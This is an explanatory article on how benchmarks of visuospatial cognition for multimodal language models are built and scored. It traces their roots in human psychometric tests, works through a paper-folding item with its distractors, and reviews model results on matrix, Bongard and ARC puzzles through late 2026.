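# What benchmarks of visuospatial cognition can and cannot show about multimodal language models

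## What do tests of visuospatial cognition ask for?

Visuospatial cognition is thinking about shapes and their positions. It includes noticing what several figures have in common, picturing an object from another side, and judging whether two pieces fit together. Psychologists have tested it in people since the early twentieth century, mostly with paper puzzles that need little language. AI researchers now give similar puzzles to multimodal models, which are large language models that take both images and text as input. A benchmark is a set of such puzzles with a fixed way of scoring. Each item in a benchmark consists of a question, its picture, its correct answer and any answer options.

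Tests of visuospatial cognition usually produce a percentage of correct answers, which is easier to obtain than to interpret. Readers will take a score on a test called "mental rotation" as a measure of mental rotation, but whether they should depends on what the test items require.

### Three example items

Visual abstraction means finding the rule or category that several different-looking figures share and applying it to a new figure. For example, a puzzle might show a circle, a triangle, a square, an egg shape, a long thin rectangle and a half-disc on the left of a page, and a star, a crescent, a letter L, a boomerang, a plus sign and a gear wheel on the right. The solver has to decide which side a heart belongs on. Every shape on the left is convex, meaning that its outline has no dents, and every shape on the right has at least one dent. A heart has a dent at the top, so it belongs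 on the right. The solver also has to discover that size and number of corners don't matter.

Mental transformation means working out what a figure looks like after someone turns, folds, unfolds or reflects it. In a paper-folding test, the solver sees drawings of a sheet being folded and punched, and picks the drawing of the open sheet. If someone folds the right half of a square sheet over the left and punches one hole through both layers near the top left corner, the open sheet has two holes at the same height, one near each top corner, because the fold line acts as a mirror. If the sides of the sheet run from 0 to 1, the fold carries each point (x, y) on the right half to (1 − x, y), so a punch at (0.2, 0.9) also leaves a hole at (0.8, 0.9). If they also fold the bottom half up over the top before punching, the same punch goes through four layers and leaves two more holes, at (0.2, 0.1)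 and (0.8, 0.1).

Composition means working out what whole a set of parts makes, or which parts make a given whole. For example, a test item might show the outline of a square beside five loose pieces: two identical right-angled triangles (each half the square), a narrow strip, a half-disc and a small square. The two triangles fill the outline when their long edges meet, and the other pieces are left over. Puzzles with tangrams or cube nets (flat patterns of six squares that may or may not fold into a cube) also test composition. Cube nets involve folding too, which is a transformation, so the line between composition and transformation is partly a convention.

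### The human tests behind them

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John C. Raven published in 1938, is the best-known test of visual abstraction. Each item is a grid of figures with one cell empty, and the solver chooses the figure that completes the patterns. For example, the shape might change from row to row while the number of dots inside it rises by one from column to column. Some school tests use a smaller grid. Riverside Insights' *Nonverbal Battery Subtest Items* describes a two-by-two version in which students work out how the first two figures are related and apply the same relation to the third.

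Psychologists considered matrices a measure of fluid intelligence. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, a study of adolescents, defines fluid intelligence as the deliberate solving of new problems that a person's existing knowledge cannot resolve. Its counterpart, crystallized intelligence, is the use of knowledge and skills from education and experience, and a vocabulary test is a typical measure of it. Raymond Cattell is usually credited with the distinction, but Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, concluded from the letters of Cattell and Donald Hebb that Cattell had adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them.

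Fluid intelligence is not specifically a visual ability. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, offers matrices alongside series of figures, numbers and letters to measure the inductive part of fluid reasoning. The figures in a matrix are a convenient way to pose a problem that needs no vocabulary.

Bongard problems, the model for the convex-shapes example above, were meant to demonstrate the gap between human cognition and pattern recognition by computer, rather than to rank people. Each has six boxes that obey a rule and six that do not, and the solver states the rule in words. The Russian computer scientist M. M. Bongard published one hundred of them in the appendix of a 1967 book. According to Foundalis's *Research on the Bongard Problems*, they became more widely known in the West through Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Foundalis regards speed at solving them as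 evidence for only some specific aspects of intelligence.

These problems are hard for a program because no picture has a meaning by itself. In *BONGARD-LOGO*, a set of 12,000 computer-made problems in the same style, Nie, Yu and colleagues point out that an equilateral triangle may stand for "equilateral triangle" in one problem and "convex shape" in another. The solver can tell which only by looking at the other pictures. In their version, the solver no longer states the rule but sorts new pictures by it, which is easier to score.

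The study of mental rotation began with Shepard and Metzler's *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), an experiment in which eight adults each compared 1,600 pairs of line drawings. The drawings showed ten unfamiliar objects, each an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations that differed by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other and was also at a different orientation. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could while keeping errors low.

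The "different" objects were mirror images because mirror images have the same parts in the same sizes. If the objects had been different shapes, a participant could have spotted a distinguishing feature, such as a longer arm, and answered without mentally rotating anything.

For "same" pairs, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects. It went from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, depending on the person. The average slope corresponds to a speed of roughly 60 degrees per second, which gives an approximate formula:

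T(θ) ≈ 1 + θ/60

Here T is the time in seconds and θ is the angle in degrees, so a difference of 90 degrees takes about 2.5 seconds. The line was nearly the same for objects rotated in depth as for drawings rotated on the page, even though rotation in depth changes the drawing far more. All the participants reported imagining one object turning until it lined up with the other. The times are consistent with those reports, but other psychologists have proposed explanations that don't involve a rotating image, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* explains.

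The evidence came from how long participants took to answer. They answered 96.8 percent of the pairs correctly, but accuracy alone would have shown only that they could do the task, not how they did it.

Vandenberg and Kuse (1978), in *Mental Rotations, a Group Test of Three-Dimensional Spatial Visualization*, turned the same figures into a paper-and-pencil test. In the later version that *Which Cognitive Abilities Make the Difference?* describes, the solver sees a target figure and four others, and has to find the two that are rotated copies of the target. The score is the number of correct answers, so the test no longer measures the linear relation between angle and response time, the most striking result of the 1971 experiment. Vandenberg and Kuse instead supported their test by showing that its scores correlated strongly with scores on other tests of spatial visualization and had virtually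 no association with tests of verbal ability.

Paper folding and form board items come from a collection of research tests by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Researchers often cite it under the name of Ruth Ekstrom, one of its editors. The 1976 edition, *Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests*, contains 72 tests for 23 "factors". A factor is a statistical grouping of tests in which people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Three tests come under the factor Visualization. In the Form Board Test, the solver marks which of five shaded pieces fit together into a given outline. The Paper Folding Test uses the folds and punched holes described above, with five options per item. In the Surface Development Test, the solver matches the edges of a flat pattern with those of the solid it would fold into.

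The manual of the previous edition, *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors* (French, Ekstrom and Price, 1963), defines Visualization as the ability to change the mental image of a spatial pattern into a different arrangement. Psychologists now usually call this spatial visualization. French and colleagues distinguish it from Spatial Orientation, in which the observer stays in the scene as a point of reference, but they admit that the distinction is often unclear. For example, *R-Cube-SR Test* places the Vandenberg and Kuse test of mental rotation midway between tests of visualization and tests of spatial relations. French and colleagues also say that they call factors abilities for convenience, and that their project found nothing to support or contradict that reading.

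Psychologists therefore distinguish at least two constructs, reasoning and spatial visualization, and research on people often measures them separately. *Accelerated epigenetic age is associated with whole-brain functional connectivity*, a study of older adults, uses matrices to measure reasoning, and paper folding and form boards to measure spatial visualization. AI benchmarks can group abilities differently. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) treats both abstraction and transformation as facets of fluid reasoning. Two benchmarks may thus use nearly the same items but give the score different names.

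### How a picture enters a language model

When a typical multimodal model is given the Paper Folding Test, software first cuts the image of the page into a grid of small squares called patches. An image of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that carry information about each patch's content and position. A further step converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text, and the language model then processes the image and the question as one sequence.

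The answer is usually text because the core of the system is a language model, which developers trained to predict the next piece of text. Some models can also produce images or run image-editing code, but an item with lettered options needs only a letter in reply. Any "turning" or "folding" has to happen in the model's internal numbers, in the text it writes before answering, or in whatever outside tools it has, and a grader who sees only the letter can't tell which.

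### From a score to an ability

A construct is an ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. For example, an examiner can see which answers a person marks on a test of spatial visualization, but cannot see the person visualizing.

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. Vandenberg and Kuse reported a correlation of .83 between two sittings of their test, where 1 would mean that the second scores could be predicted exactly from the first. They also reported an internal consistency of .88, which reflects how closely scores on the test's items are related. A highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. If the correct answer to every paper folding item were option C, a solver who noticed this would get a perfect score every time without unfolding anything.

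Chance level, the score to expect from random guessing, depends on a test's format. It is 20 percent with five options, as in the Paper Folding Test. Some researchers correct for guessing, as in *Symmetry and spatial ability enhance change detection in visuospatial structures*, where the score is the number of right answers minus a quarter of the number of wrong ones. Someone who guesses on all 20 items can then expect 4 − 16/4 = 0. In the Vandenberg and Kuse format, four figures make six possible pairs, so if an item counts only when both choices are right, the chance level is one in six, or about 17 percent. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted the test for models so that only one of the four figures is correct. This raises the chance level to 25 percent, a score that would be better than guessing in the original format.

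A distractor is a wrong answer option, often designed to attract a particular mistake. For the sheet with a single fold, a good distractor would show two holes, the right number, but wrongly put both on the left side, one above the other. A solver who reflected the punch across a horizontal line instead of the vertical fold would choose it.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The pattern Vandenberg and Kuse found is such evidence, because scores on a test of spatial visualization should correlate with scores on other spatial tests and not with vocabulary scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) traces this idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 described a construct as a position in a network of expected relations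 with other constructs and with observable results. In their view, a test gains support when its scores relate to other measures as the network predicts.

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a set of paper folding items correctly. The narrowest conclusion is that it did well on those items, in that format. A somewhat wider one is that it would do well on new paper folding items. A still wider one is that it has the ability psychologists call spatial visualization, and the widest is that it can reason visually. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before it. Decades of correlations between human test scores support inferring spatial visualization from paper folding in people, but they don't show that the inference holds for models.

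Readers tend to go straight from a test score to a claim about general ability. Freiesleben warns that people interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would for another person, and then assume the model has related capabilities. Ramakrishnan and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks on judging an AI system's general competence from a single task: "Usually that estimate is wildly overinflated." Readers can also underestimate a model from a low score, for example by concluding from wrong answers about folded paper that it cannot reason about what it sees.

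## How is a benchmark of this kind built?

The designers of a benchmark first decide which abilities to test and which tasks will represent them. They also need items, suitable wrong options, a way to control difficulty, people to compare the models with, and a scoring rule. Mind's Eye, a set of 800 multiple-choice items, is the main example here because Sinha and colleagues describe most of these decisions in detail.

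### Choosing the abilities and the tasks

Sinha and colleagues start from fluid intelligence and divide its visual side into Abstraction, Relation and Transformation. Relation means working out how the parts of one figure correspond to those of another, as in an analogy. Transformation includes rotating, folding and assembling shapes.

The paper's title lists a different set of three, "Visual Abstraction, Transformation and Composition". The July 2026 conference version by Sinha and colleagues has the same mismatch between title and abstract. In the benchmark, composition is one task within Transformation, while Relation, which the title omits, has three tasks.

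There are eight tasks with 100 items each.

| Task | Part | What the solver has to do | Options | Skills marked in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Relation Abstraction | Abstraction | Find the figure that lacks a property the other five share, such as being convex | 6 | Relational mapping, symmetry |
| Hierarchical Pattern Equivalence | Abstraction | Find the drawing that does not repeat a pattern at smaller scales, as nested circles do | 4 | Relational mapping, composition |
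| Dynamic Structural Correspondence | Relation | Follow two changing shapes through four frames and choose the fifth | 4 | Mental rotation, relational mapping |
| Visual Conceptual Slippage | Relation | Find the panel that breaks a shared concept, such as equal spacing | 6 | Relational mapping, slippage (moving from one concept to a related one) |
| Symmetric Structures | Relation | Find the line drawing that has no symmetry | 4 | Symmetry |
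| Mental Transformation | Transformation | Choose the rotated copy of an object made of cubes | 4 | Mental rotation, symmetry |
| Paper Folding | Transformation | Choose the pattern of holes in the unfolded sheet | 4 | Folding, symmetry |
| Mental Composition | Transformation | Choose the solid that a flat net folds into | 4 | Composition |

The last column comes from what psychometricians call a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each task should require. Such a table can help locate a weakness. For example, if a model failed the four tasks marked for symmetry and passed the other four, difficulty with symmetry would be the obvious explanation.

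The Q-matrix in Mind's Eye doesn't match the text that explains it. Sinha and colleagues write that it maps the tasks to Abstraction, Relation and Transformation, and codes Visual Relation Abstraction purely as Abstraction. The table instead has six skills, none of which is abstraction, and lists that task under relational mapping and symmetry. The text also places Symmetric Structures between Relation and Transformation, while the table assigns it only one skill. The table doesn't mark Mental Composition as requiring folding, although the solver has to fold a net. These mismatches don't change the score on any task, but they would mislead anyone who used the table to infer which skill a model lacks.

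The questions are also less varied than the task names suggest. In four of the eight tasks, the model has to pick the odd one out. Visual Relation Abstraction, which counts as Abstraction, and Visual Conceptual Slippage, which counts as Relation, use identically worded questions with different pictures. In Hierarchical Pattern Equivalence, the odd drawing consists of random disconnected strokes, so a solver could probably find it by looking for the messy one, without noticing that the others repeat at smaller scales.

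Most of the tasks derive from human tests, but the adaptations are sometimes loose. In the Mind's Eye version of a Bongard problem, five figures share a property and one does not, and the answer is a letter instead of the rule in words. Any evidence about what the original measures in people came from the original format.

### Where the items come from

A computer program draws every item in Mind's Eye. This method, called procedural generation, lets designers control two kinds of settings. Structural settings, such as the size of a rotation or the depth of a nested pattern, should determine how hard an item is. Nuisance settings, such as colour and layout, should make no difference to a solver who has the ability being tested. Sinha and colleagues vary the two kinds independently to prevent coincidences that a model could exploit, such as the correct option usually being blue.

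In practice, the separation is incomplete. Easy items in Mental Composition use simple solids with uniform colouring, while hard items use complex solids with confusing colours. Because shape and colour change together, a lower score on the hard items could come from either. Sinha and colleagues also list the number of folds as a structural setting, but the paper folding program they describe always makes two folds.

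Generating items with a program has two large advantages. The correct answer is known from how the program built the item, and the program can produce new items with almost no extra effort. Sinha and colleagues also supply a separate set of 20,000 items for training. The main disadvantage is that all the items in a task come from one procedure, so a high score may reflect only skill with items made that way. Sinha and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to natural images.

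Another way to get items is to digitize an existing human test. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFactor, a benchmark made from the 1976 ETS kit. The team began with the kit's 72 tests and dropped four that require drawing, three that require listening, and 45 that work with text alone. That left 20, including the Form Board, Paper Folding and Surface Development tests. The team scanned the pictures and took the answers from the manuals. Two language models shortened the instructions, and a person checked the shortened versions against the originals.

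This approach preserves a link to decades of research on people but loses some of the original test conditions. The kit's Identical Pictures Test belongs to a factor called Perceptual Speed, yet VisFactor scores only whether answers are correct. In the kit's memory tests, people study a page and then answer without it, whereas a model receives pictures of the study page and the question page together. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these tests measure whether a model attends to the right content, rather than what it remembers. They keep the old names to match the kit's categories.

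The kit is also fixed, and anyone can download it. Models may have met the items in training, and future developers could train on them deliberately. Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote generators for 12 of the 20 tests. ETS allows academic use of the PDF but requires royalties from researchers who print test booklets. Yuan and colleagues argue that they owe none because they neither print the forms nor administer the tests to people. Their claim not to test people is hard to reconcile with their human baseline, for which students took a digital version.

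Other designers collect puzzles by hand. The items in *M3GIA* (2024), a benchmark of five broad cognitive factors, come from native-language sources in six languages, which avoids awkward translations. Hand-collected puzzles can also be more varied than the output of one program. But the original writers set their difficulty and appearance, and puzzles from public sources may already be in a model's training data. In *PURESPACE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that manual design and proprietary test material, as in the exam-based 11Plus-Bench, make a benchmark hard to enlarge and its difficulty hard to control.

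The alternative Li and colleagues offer, PureSpace, is a generator that invents solid objects. Each object is a stack of flat levels, like a stepped building. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the number of levels and give each a height.
2. Draw the outline of the lowest level on a grid of 20 by 20 squares by choosing a set number of corners.
3. Choose the corners of the next level from points within the outline below it, so that nothing overhangs.
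4. Repeat until every level has an outline.

The numbers of levels and corners control the object's complexity. The program made more than 100,000 objects, and each can appear in three tasks. The solver chooses a rotated view of the object, its view from above, or the piece that would complete it to a cube, in one task each. Using the same object in all three tasks makes scores easier to compare, because a difference between them can't come from one task having more complicated objects.

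### A paper folding item, worked by hand

A small example shows what a generator has to compute. A square sheet measures 4 by 4 units and has its lower left corner at (0, 0), with x increasing to the right and y upward.

1. Fold the left half over the right half. The crease is the line x = 2, and each point (x, y) on the left lands at (4 − x, y).
2. Fold the top half down over the bottom half. The crease is the line y = 2, and each point (x, y) at the top lands at (x, 4 − y). The folded sheet now has four layers and covers only the lower right quarter of the original square.
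3. Punch a hole through all four layers at (3, 1).
4. Undo the second fold. The hole at (3, 1) stays, and its reflection across y = 2 gives another at (3, 3).
5. Undo the first fold. The reflections of both holes across x = 2 are (1, 1) and (1, 3).

The correct option therefore shows holes at (3, 1), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3).

Each wrong option should show what a solver would get by making one particular mistake:

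| Mistake | What the solver does | Holes in the option |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Undoes the second fold but forgets the first | (3, 1), (3, 3) |
| Reflecting only the original hole | Reflects (3, 1) across each crease but never reflects the new holes | (3, 1), (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Misplacing a crease | Undoes both folds but puts the vertical crease at x = 2.5 | (3, 1), (3, 3), (2, 1), (2, 3) |

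The third distractor has the correct number of holes. Without it, a solver could reason that two folds make four layers and pick the only option with four holes, without considering where the holes are.

Even so, a solver can get this item right without reflecting the hole. Because the punch is in the middle of the folded sheet, sliding the hole two units left and two units up produces the same pattern. Moving the punch to (3.5, 1) fixes this, because reflection then puts the two left-hand holes at x = 0.5, while sliding puts them at x = 1.5. The item also doesn't test whether the solver undid the folds in the right order, since with one vertical and one horizontal crease through the centre, both orders give the same result. A designer could test order by adding a diagonal fold.

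### Designing the wrong options

The Mind's Eye generator places a hole at random in a folded square or hexagonal sheet, then unfolds the sheet by the same kind of repeated reflection. It makes wrong options by removing, mirroring or randomizing holes. In the example above, reflecting the whole correct pattern across either crease leaves it unchanged, so a generator has to check that a mirrored option differs from the correct answer.

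Sinha and colleagues also design distractors around specific confusions in the other tasks. In Mental Transformation, a distractor may be the mirror image of the object or may have its coloured blocks in a different order. In Dynamic Structural Correspondence, it may apply the right movement to the wrong shape. According to the appendix, though, each item has only one such distractor, and the other wrong options are ordinary. Researchers can learn little about what went wrong when a model chooses an ordinary one, and the models' errors did not cluster on the special distractors.

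In PureSpace, a wrong option starts as a copy of the correct object. The program moves one corner on one level and rebuilds the object with every other corner in place. It keeps the result only if its edges connect differently from the original's. A second check compares the pictures pixel by pixel and discards wrong options that look too much like the right one. These checks protect against items with two defensible answers, which would penalize a capable solver.

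### Setting the difficulty

PureSpace has a hard setting, where the wrong options are the altered copies, and an easy setting, where they are unrelated objects from the same collection. Li and colleagues tested 16 people on a sample of 60 questions. As expected, the participants scored slightly lower on hard items (94.2 percent) than on easy ones (97.1 percent).

Eight of the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested did better on the hard items than on the easy ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 36.3 percent on easy items and 44.5 percent on hard ones. They take the lack of a clear relationship between difficulty and score as a sign that models lack genuine spatial understanding.

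The way the program makes the distractors may be another reason. If each of the three altered copies has a different corner moved, the correct option differs from every distractor in one corner, while any two distractors differ from each other in two. A solver could then find the correct option by choosing the one that most resembles the rest, without looking at the question.

GPT-4o's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its score rose from 36 to 57 percent for views from above, where all the options share one viewpoint. It fell slightly, from 37 to 34 percent, for rotation, where the program draws objects from two directions and the options are harder to compare. Testing models on the options alone would show whether the explanation is correct. Until someone does that, we can safely call these items hard for people, but perhaps not for models.

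Yuan and colleagues control difficulty by changing the problem. Their generators can add folds to a paper folding item, enlarge a grid or cover more of a picture. They made easy, normal and hard versions, with the normal version matching the original test. On paper folding, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 90 percent on the easy version, 80 percent on the normal one and 40 percent on the hard one, which has up to five folds. So the number of folds affects difficulty for at least one strong model. This is harder to check with a weak model, which may fail at every level.

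Designers can also set difficulty by testing items on people. Sinha and colleagues vary the structure of their items, but they assign the final difficulty labels based on how many of five people answered each item correctly.

### Collecting a human baseline

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, provided that people answer the same items under similar conditions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 45 percent is poor or whether the items are so difficult or badly drawn that people do no better.

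For Mind's Eye, 30 adults aged 20 to 40 completed eight practice examples and then answered five questions from each task. They averaged about 80 percent, while none of the tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached 50 percent. Sinha and colleagues recruited the participants through university mailing lists and professional networks, so the human average represents a fairly narrow group.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of this study. The main text lists 19 men and 11 women, while a table in the appendix lists 17 and 13. More importantly, the main text describes a pool of 20 questions per task, or 160 in all, while the appendix has exactly five people answering each item and gives difficulty labels for the whole benchmark. Thirty people answering 40 questions each would produce 1,200 answers. Five answers for each of 800 items would require 4,000, and 1,200 answers spread over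 160 items average 7.5 per item, so neither pool size fits the appendix's figure of five. If the main text is right, the human average comes from a fifth of the items that the models answered. Those items could still be a fair sample, but the paper doesn't identify them.

For VisFactor, Yuan and colleagues recruited 31 university students, who took the same digital version as the models, with the same instructions and scoring rules. The study covered 20 items from each test, and three people answered each question. The students scored 78.8 percent on average. This score can't be compared with the almost identical human score on Mind's Eye, because VisFactor has a much stricter scoring rule.

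### Choosing the answer format and the scoring rule

Multiple choice is easy to score because a program only has to compare two letters. It also lets designers use distractors that reveal particular mistakes. Mind's Eye places the correct option at random, so a model that tends to choose B gains no advantage. But a solver who can't do the task still gets a quarter of the four-option items right by guessing, and the options give away information. Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MentalBlackboard* that a solver can eliminate options, match their features to the picture, or work backward from each option to see whether it fits.

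VisFactor keeps the original options but presents them one at a time. For a paper folding item, the model gets five separate questions, each asking whether one pattern of holes is correct. It earns credit only if it answers all five correctly. Someone who flips a coin each time succeeds with probability

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3.1%

instead of the 20 percent of ordinary multiple choice. For tests in other formats, Yuan and colleagues use related methods, such as asking the same question in several wordings and requiring consistent answers. They calculate that the average chance level across the 20 tests falls from 22.47 to 2.89 percent.

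These figures assume a guesser who says yes and no equally often. In the paper folding test only one of the five options is right, so a guesser does better by saying yes less often. One who says yes a fifth of the time gets all five answers right with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8.2 percent. That is still far below 20 percent, but a score of 8 percent on this test isn't necessarily evidence of any ability.

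All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small error rates. If a person or model judges each of an item's five patterns correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 77 percent of items (0.95⁵) will be scored correct. The format changes the task too, because a solver who sees one pattern at a time has to decide whether it is right, rather than which of five is the best match.

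Yilmaz and colleagues remove the answer options. In MentalBlackboard, their paper folding benchmark, the model sees a sequence of folds and has to report every hole in the unfolded sheet, with its position, shape, size and direction. A second task gives the model the unfolded sheet and asks for the folds and the original holes. Guessing rarely works in this format. If the holes in the worked example could be at any of the nine grid points inside the 4 by 4 sheet, there would be 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible patterns with at least one hole, and a random choice among them would be right about 0.2 percent of the time.

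MentalBlackboard has two ways of scoring. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Partial accuracy gives credit for individual holes, according to the formula

partial accuracy = M / (G + max(0, P − G))

where G is the number of holes in the correct answer, P is the number the model reports, and M is the number of reported holes that match. The second part of the denominator penalizes extra holes. Without it, a model could report a hole everywhere and get full marks.

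In the worked example, where G is 4, the formula gives 2/4 to a solver who stops early and 3/4 to one who reflects only the original hole. A solver who misplaces the crease reports four holes, two of them correct, and also gets 2/4. The list of holes is therefore needed to tell this error from stopping early. An open answer may also reveal mistakes that the designers never thought of, whereas a multiple-choice item can record only the mistakes they drew as options.

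Open answers remove the help that options provide, but they require the solver to describe a spatial answer accurately in words, which is a different skill from folding. MentalBlackboard, for example, divides the sheet into 32 triangles and gives the model a numbered plan of them. A model that works out the right places but misreads the plan will report the wrong locations. Designers who want to measure folding may need both open and multiple-choice formats, because a model that does well in one and badly in the other has a problem with the format.

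Even multiple-choice answers can be hard to collect. Models often write several paragraphs before choosing, and may mention every option. Suppose a model writes that A has too few holes, that C looks close, and that the answer must be B. A program that takes the first option letter would record A, and one that searches for "the answer is" would find nothing.

Sinha and colleagues pass each reply to a second language model, Google's Gemma 3, which is told to return only the letter of the chosen option, or X if there is no clear choice. A program then compares the letter with the answer key. The second model receives the reply but not the picture or the key, so it has little opportunity to solve the item itself. It can still misread a reply, for instance one that switches answers halfway through or chooses two options. Yuan and colleagues instead tell the tested model to reply in a fixed format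 that a program can read, and allow up to three retries before counting a failure. This makes scoring more predictable, but a model that solves the puzzle and can't follow the format gets no credit. Under either method, reading a sample of replies by hand is the simplest way to find out how many of the recorded errors come from the way answers were collected.

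## How well do models find the rule behind a set of pictures?

Current models find the rule in nearly all the grid puzzles that researchers give them as text. Models usually get matrix puzzles and Bongard problems as images. The best-known scores on those two types, from models of 2023 to 2025, are well below human scores.

### Matrix puzzles and Bongard problems

*What Is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?* (Cao et al., 2024) introduced MaRs-VQA, a set of 1,440 matrix puzzles from an item bank that psychologists designed for research on people. Each puzzle is a three-by-three matrix with four options, so chance is 25 percent. The models tested in the paper did worse than people. Even a good score on such a test would need checking, because a solver could often answer the puzzles in RAVEN, an earlier computer-generated set, by looking only at the options.

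*Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a set of about 1,000 Bongard problems that use photographs instead of line drawings. As in *BONGARD-LOGO*, the solver sorts new pictures into the two groups instead of stating the rule. People were right 91 percent of the time and the best system 64 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the best system scored 14 points above chance and people scored 41 points above it.

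Scores on different Bongard-style tests aren't directly comparable, partly because the tests have different chance levels. Chance is only about 17 percent in the six-option version in Mind's Eye. Using photographs also changes the task, since a concept may depend on knowing what the objects are, which is irrelevant to a puzzle about convex shapes.

These figures are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. Scores on one set of abstraction puzzles, which developers have used to test almost every new model, changed greatly over the same period.

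### The grid puzzles of ARC

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper by the software engineer François Chollet, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by training a system on enough data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is close to what psychologists call fluid intelligence. Each ARC task therefore has its own rule, and finding it should take only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

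A task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. The same rule turns the input into the output in every pair, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. For example, the inputs might show green rings on a black background. In the outputs, the inside of each closed ring is yellow, while rings with a gap are unchanged. Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right (Moghe and Chin, 2026, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*). Random guessing is very unlikely to succeed, since even a 3 by 3 output has 10⁹ possible colourings.

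The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, plus hidden tasks for official scores. For *H-ARC* (2025), LeGris and colleagues collected attempts from about 1,700 people, who solved 64 percent of the public evaluation tasks on average.

### How the scores rose

The ARC Prize Foundation runs yearly competitions on these puzzles. In 2024 it offered a grand prize of $600,000, which nobody won. Its report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), calls this strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". Later in the month the report came out, OpenAI announced results for o3-preview, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. It scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. A year later, the foundation credited its benchmark with pinpointing the arrival of "AI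 reasoning systems" (ARC Prize, 2025).

Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but testers send them to companies' models over the internet, so they could leak. Private tasks stay on the competition's computers, where entries run offline. Public tasks are the least secure, and scores on them tend to be higher. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports an average drop of 10.8 percent from public to semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1, with individual systems ranging from a 5.0 percent gain to a 37.8 percent loss.

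*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the foundation had already concluded from the 2024 competition that it needed a harder test. The new set kept the format but used harder rules. According to the survey, Berman's system scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while Pang's fell from 77.1 to 26.0 percent. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24 percent on the private test.

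*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a human study showing that every task in ARC-AGI-2 is solvable by people with no prior training. This is good evidence that the tasks are fair, but it isn't a measure of the average human score, since a task can be solvable even if most people fail it.

Models caught up during 2026. The table gives a selection of scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the date listed for each model.

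| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | 15 October | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 14 August | 87.5% | 42.4% |

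Ten models on the full list score exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer distinguish between strong models. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2 to 95.8 percent. ARC-AGI-2 still separates smaller models well. Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Small are 9 points apart on ARC-AGI-1 but 39 points apart on ARC-AGI-2.

A score also depends on how much reasoning the testers allow. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page for one Chinese model, lists 46.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 56.0 at high effort and 61.4 at maximum effort, which costs about four cents per task. But on several of the public tasks, the model succeeded at high effort and failed at maximum effort, so a single failure doesn't prove that the model can't find the rule.

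The 2026 competition set a target of 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, with limited computing power. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the top entry would get the grand prize even if it missed the target, because this was the track's last year. ARC Prize released the results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes this as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

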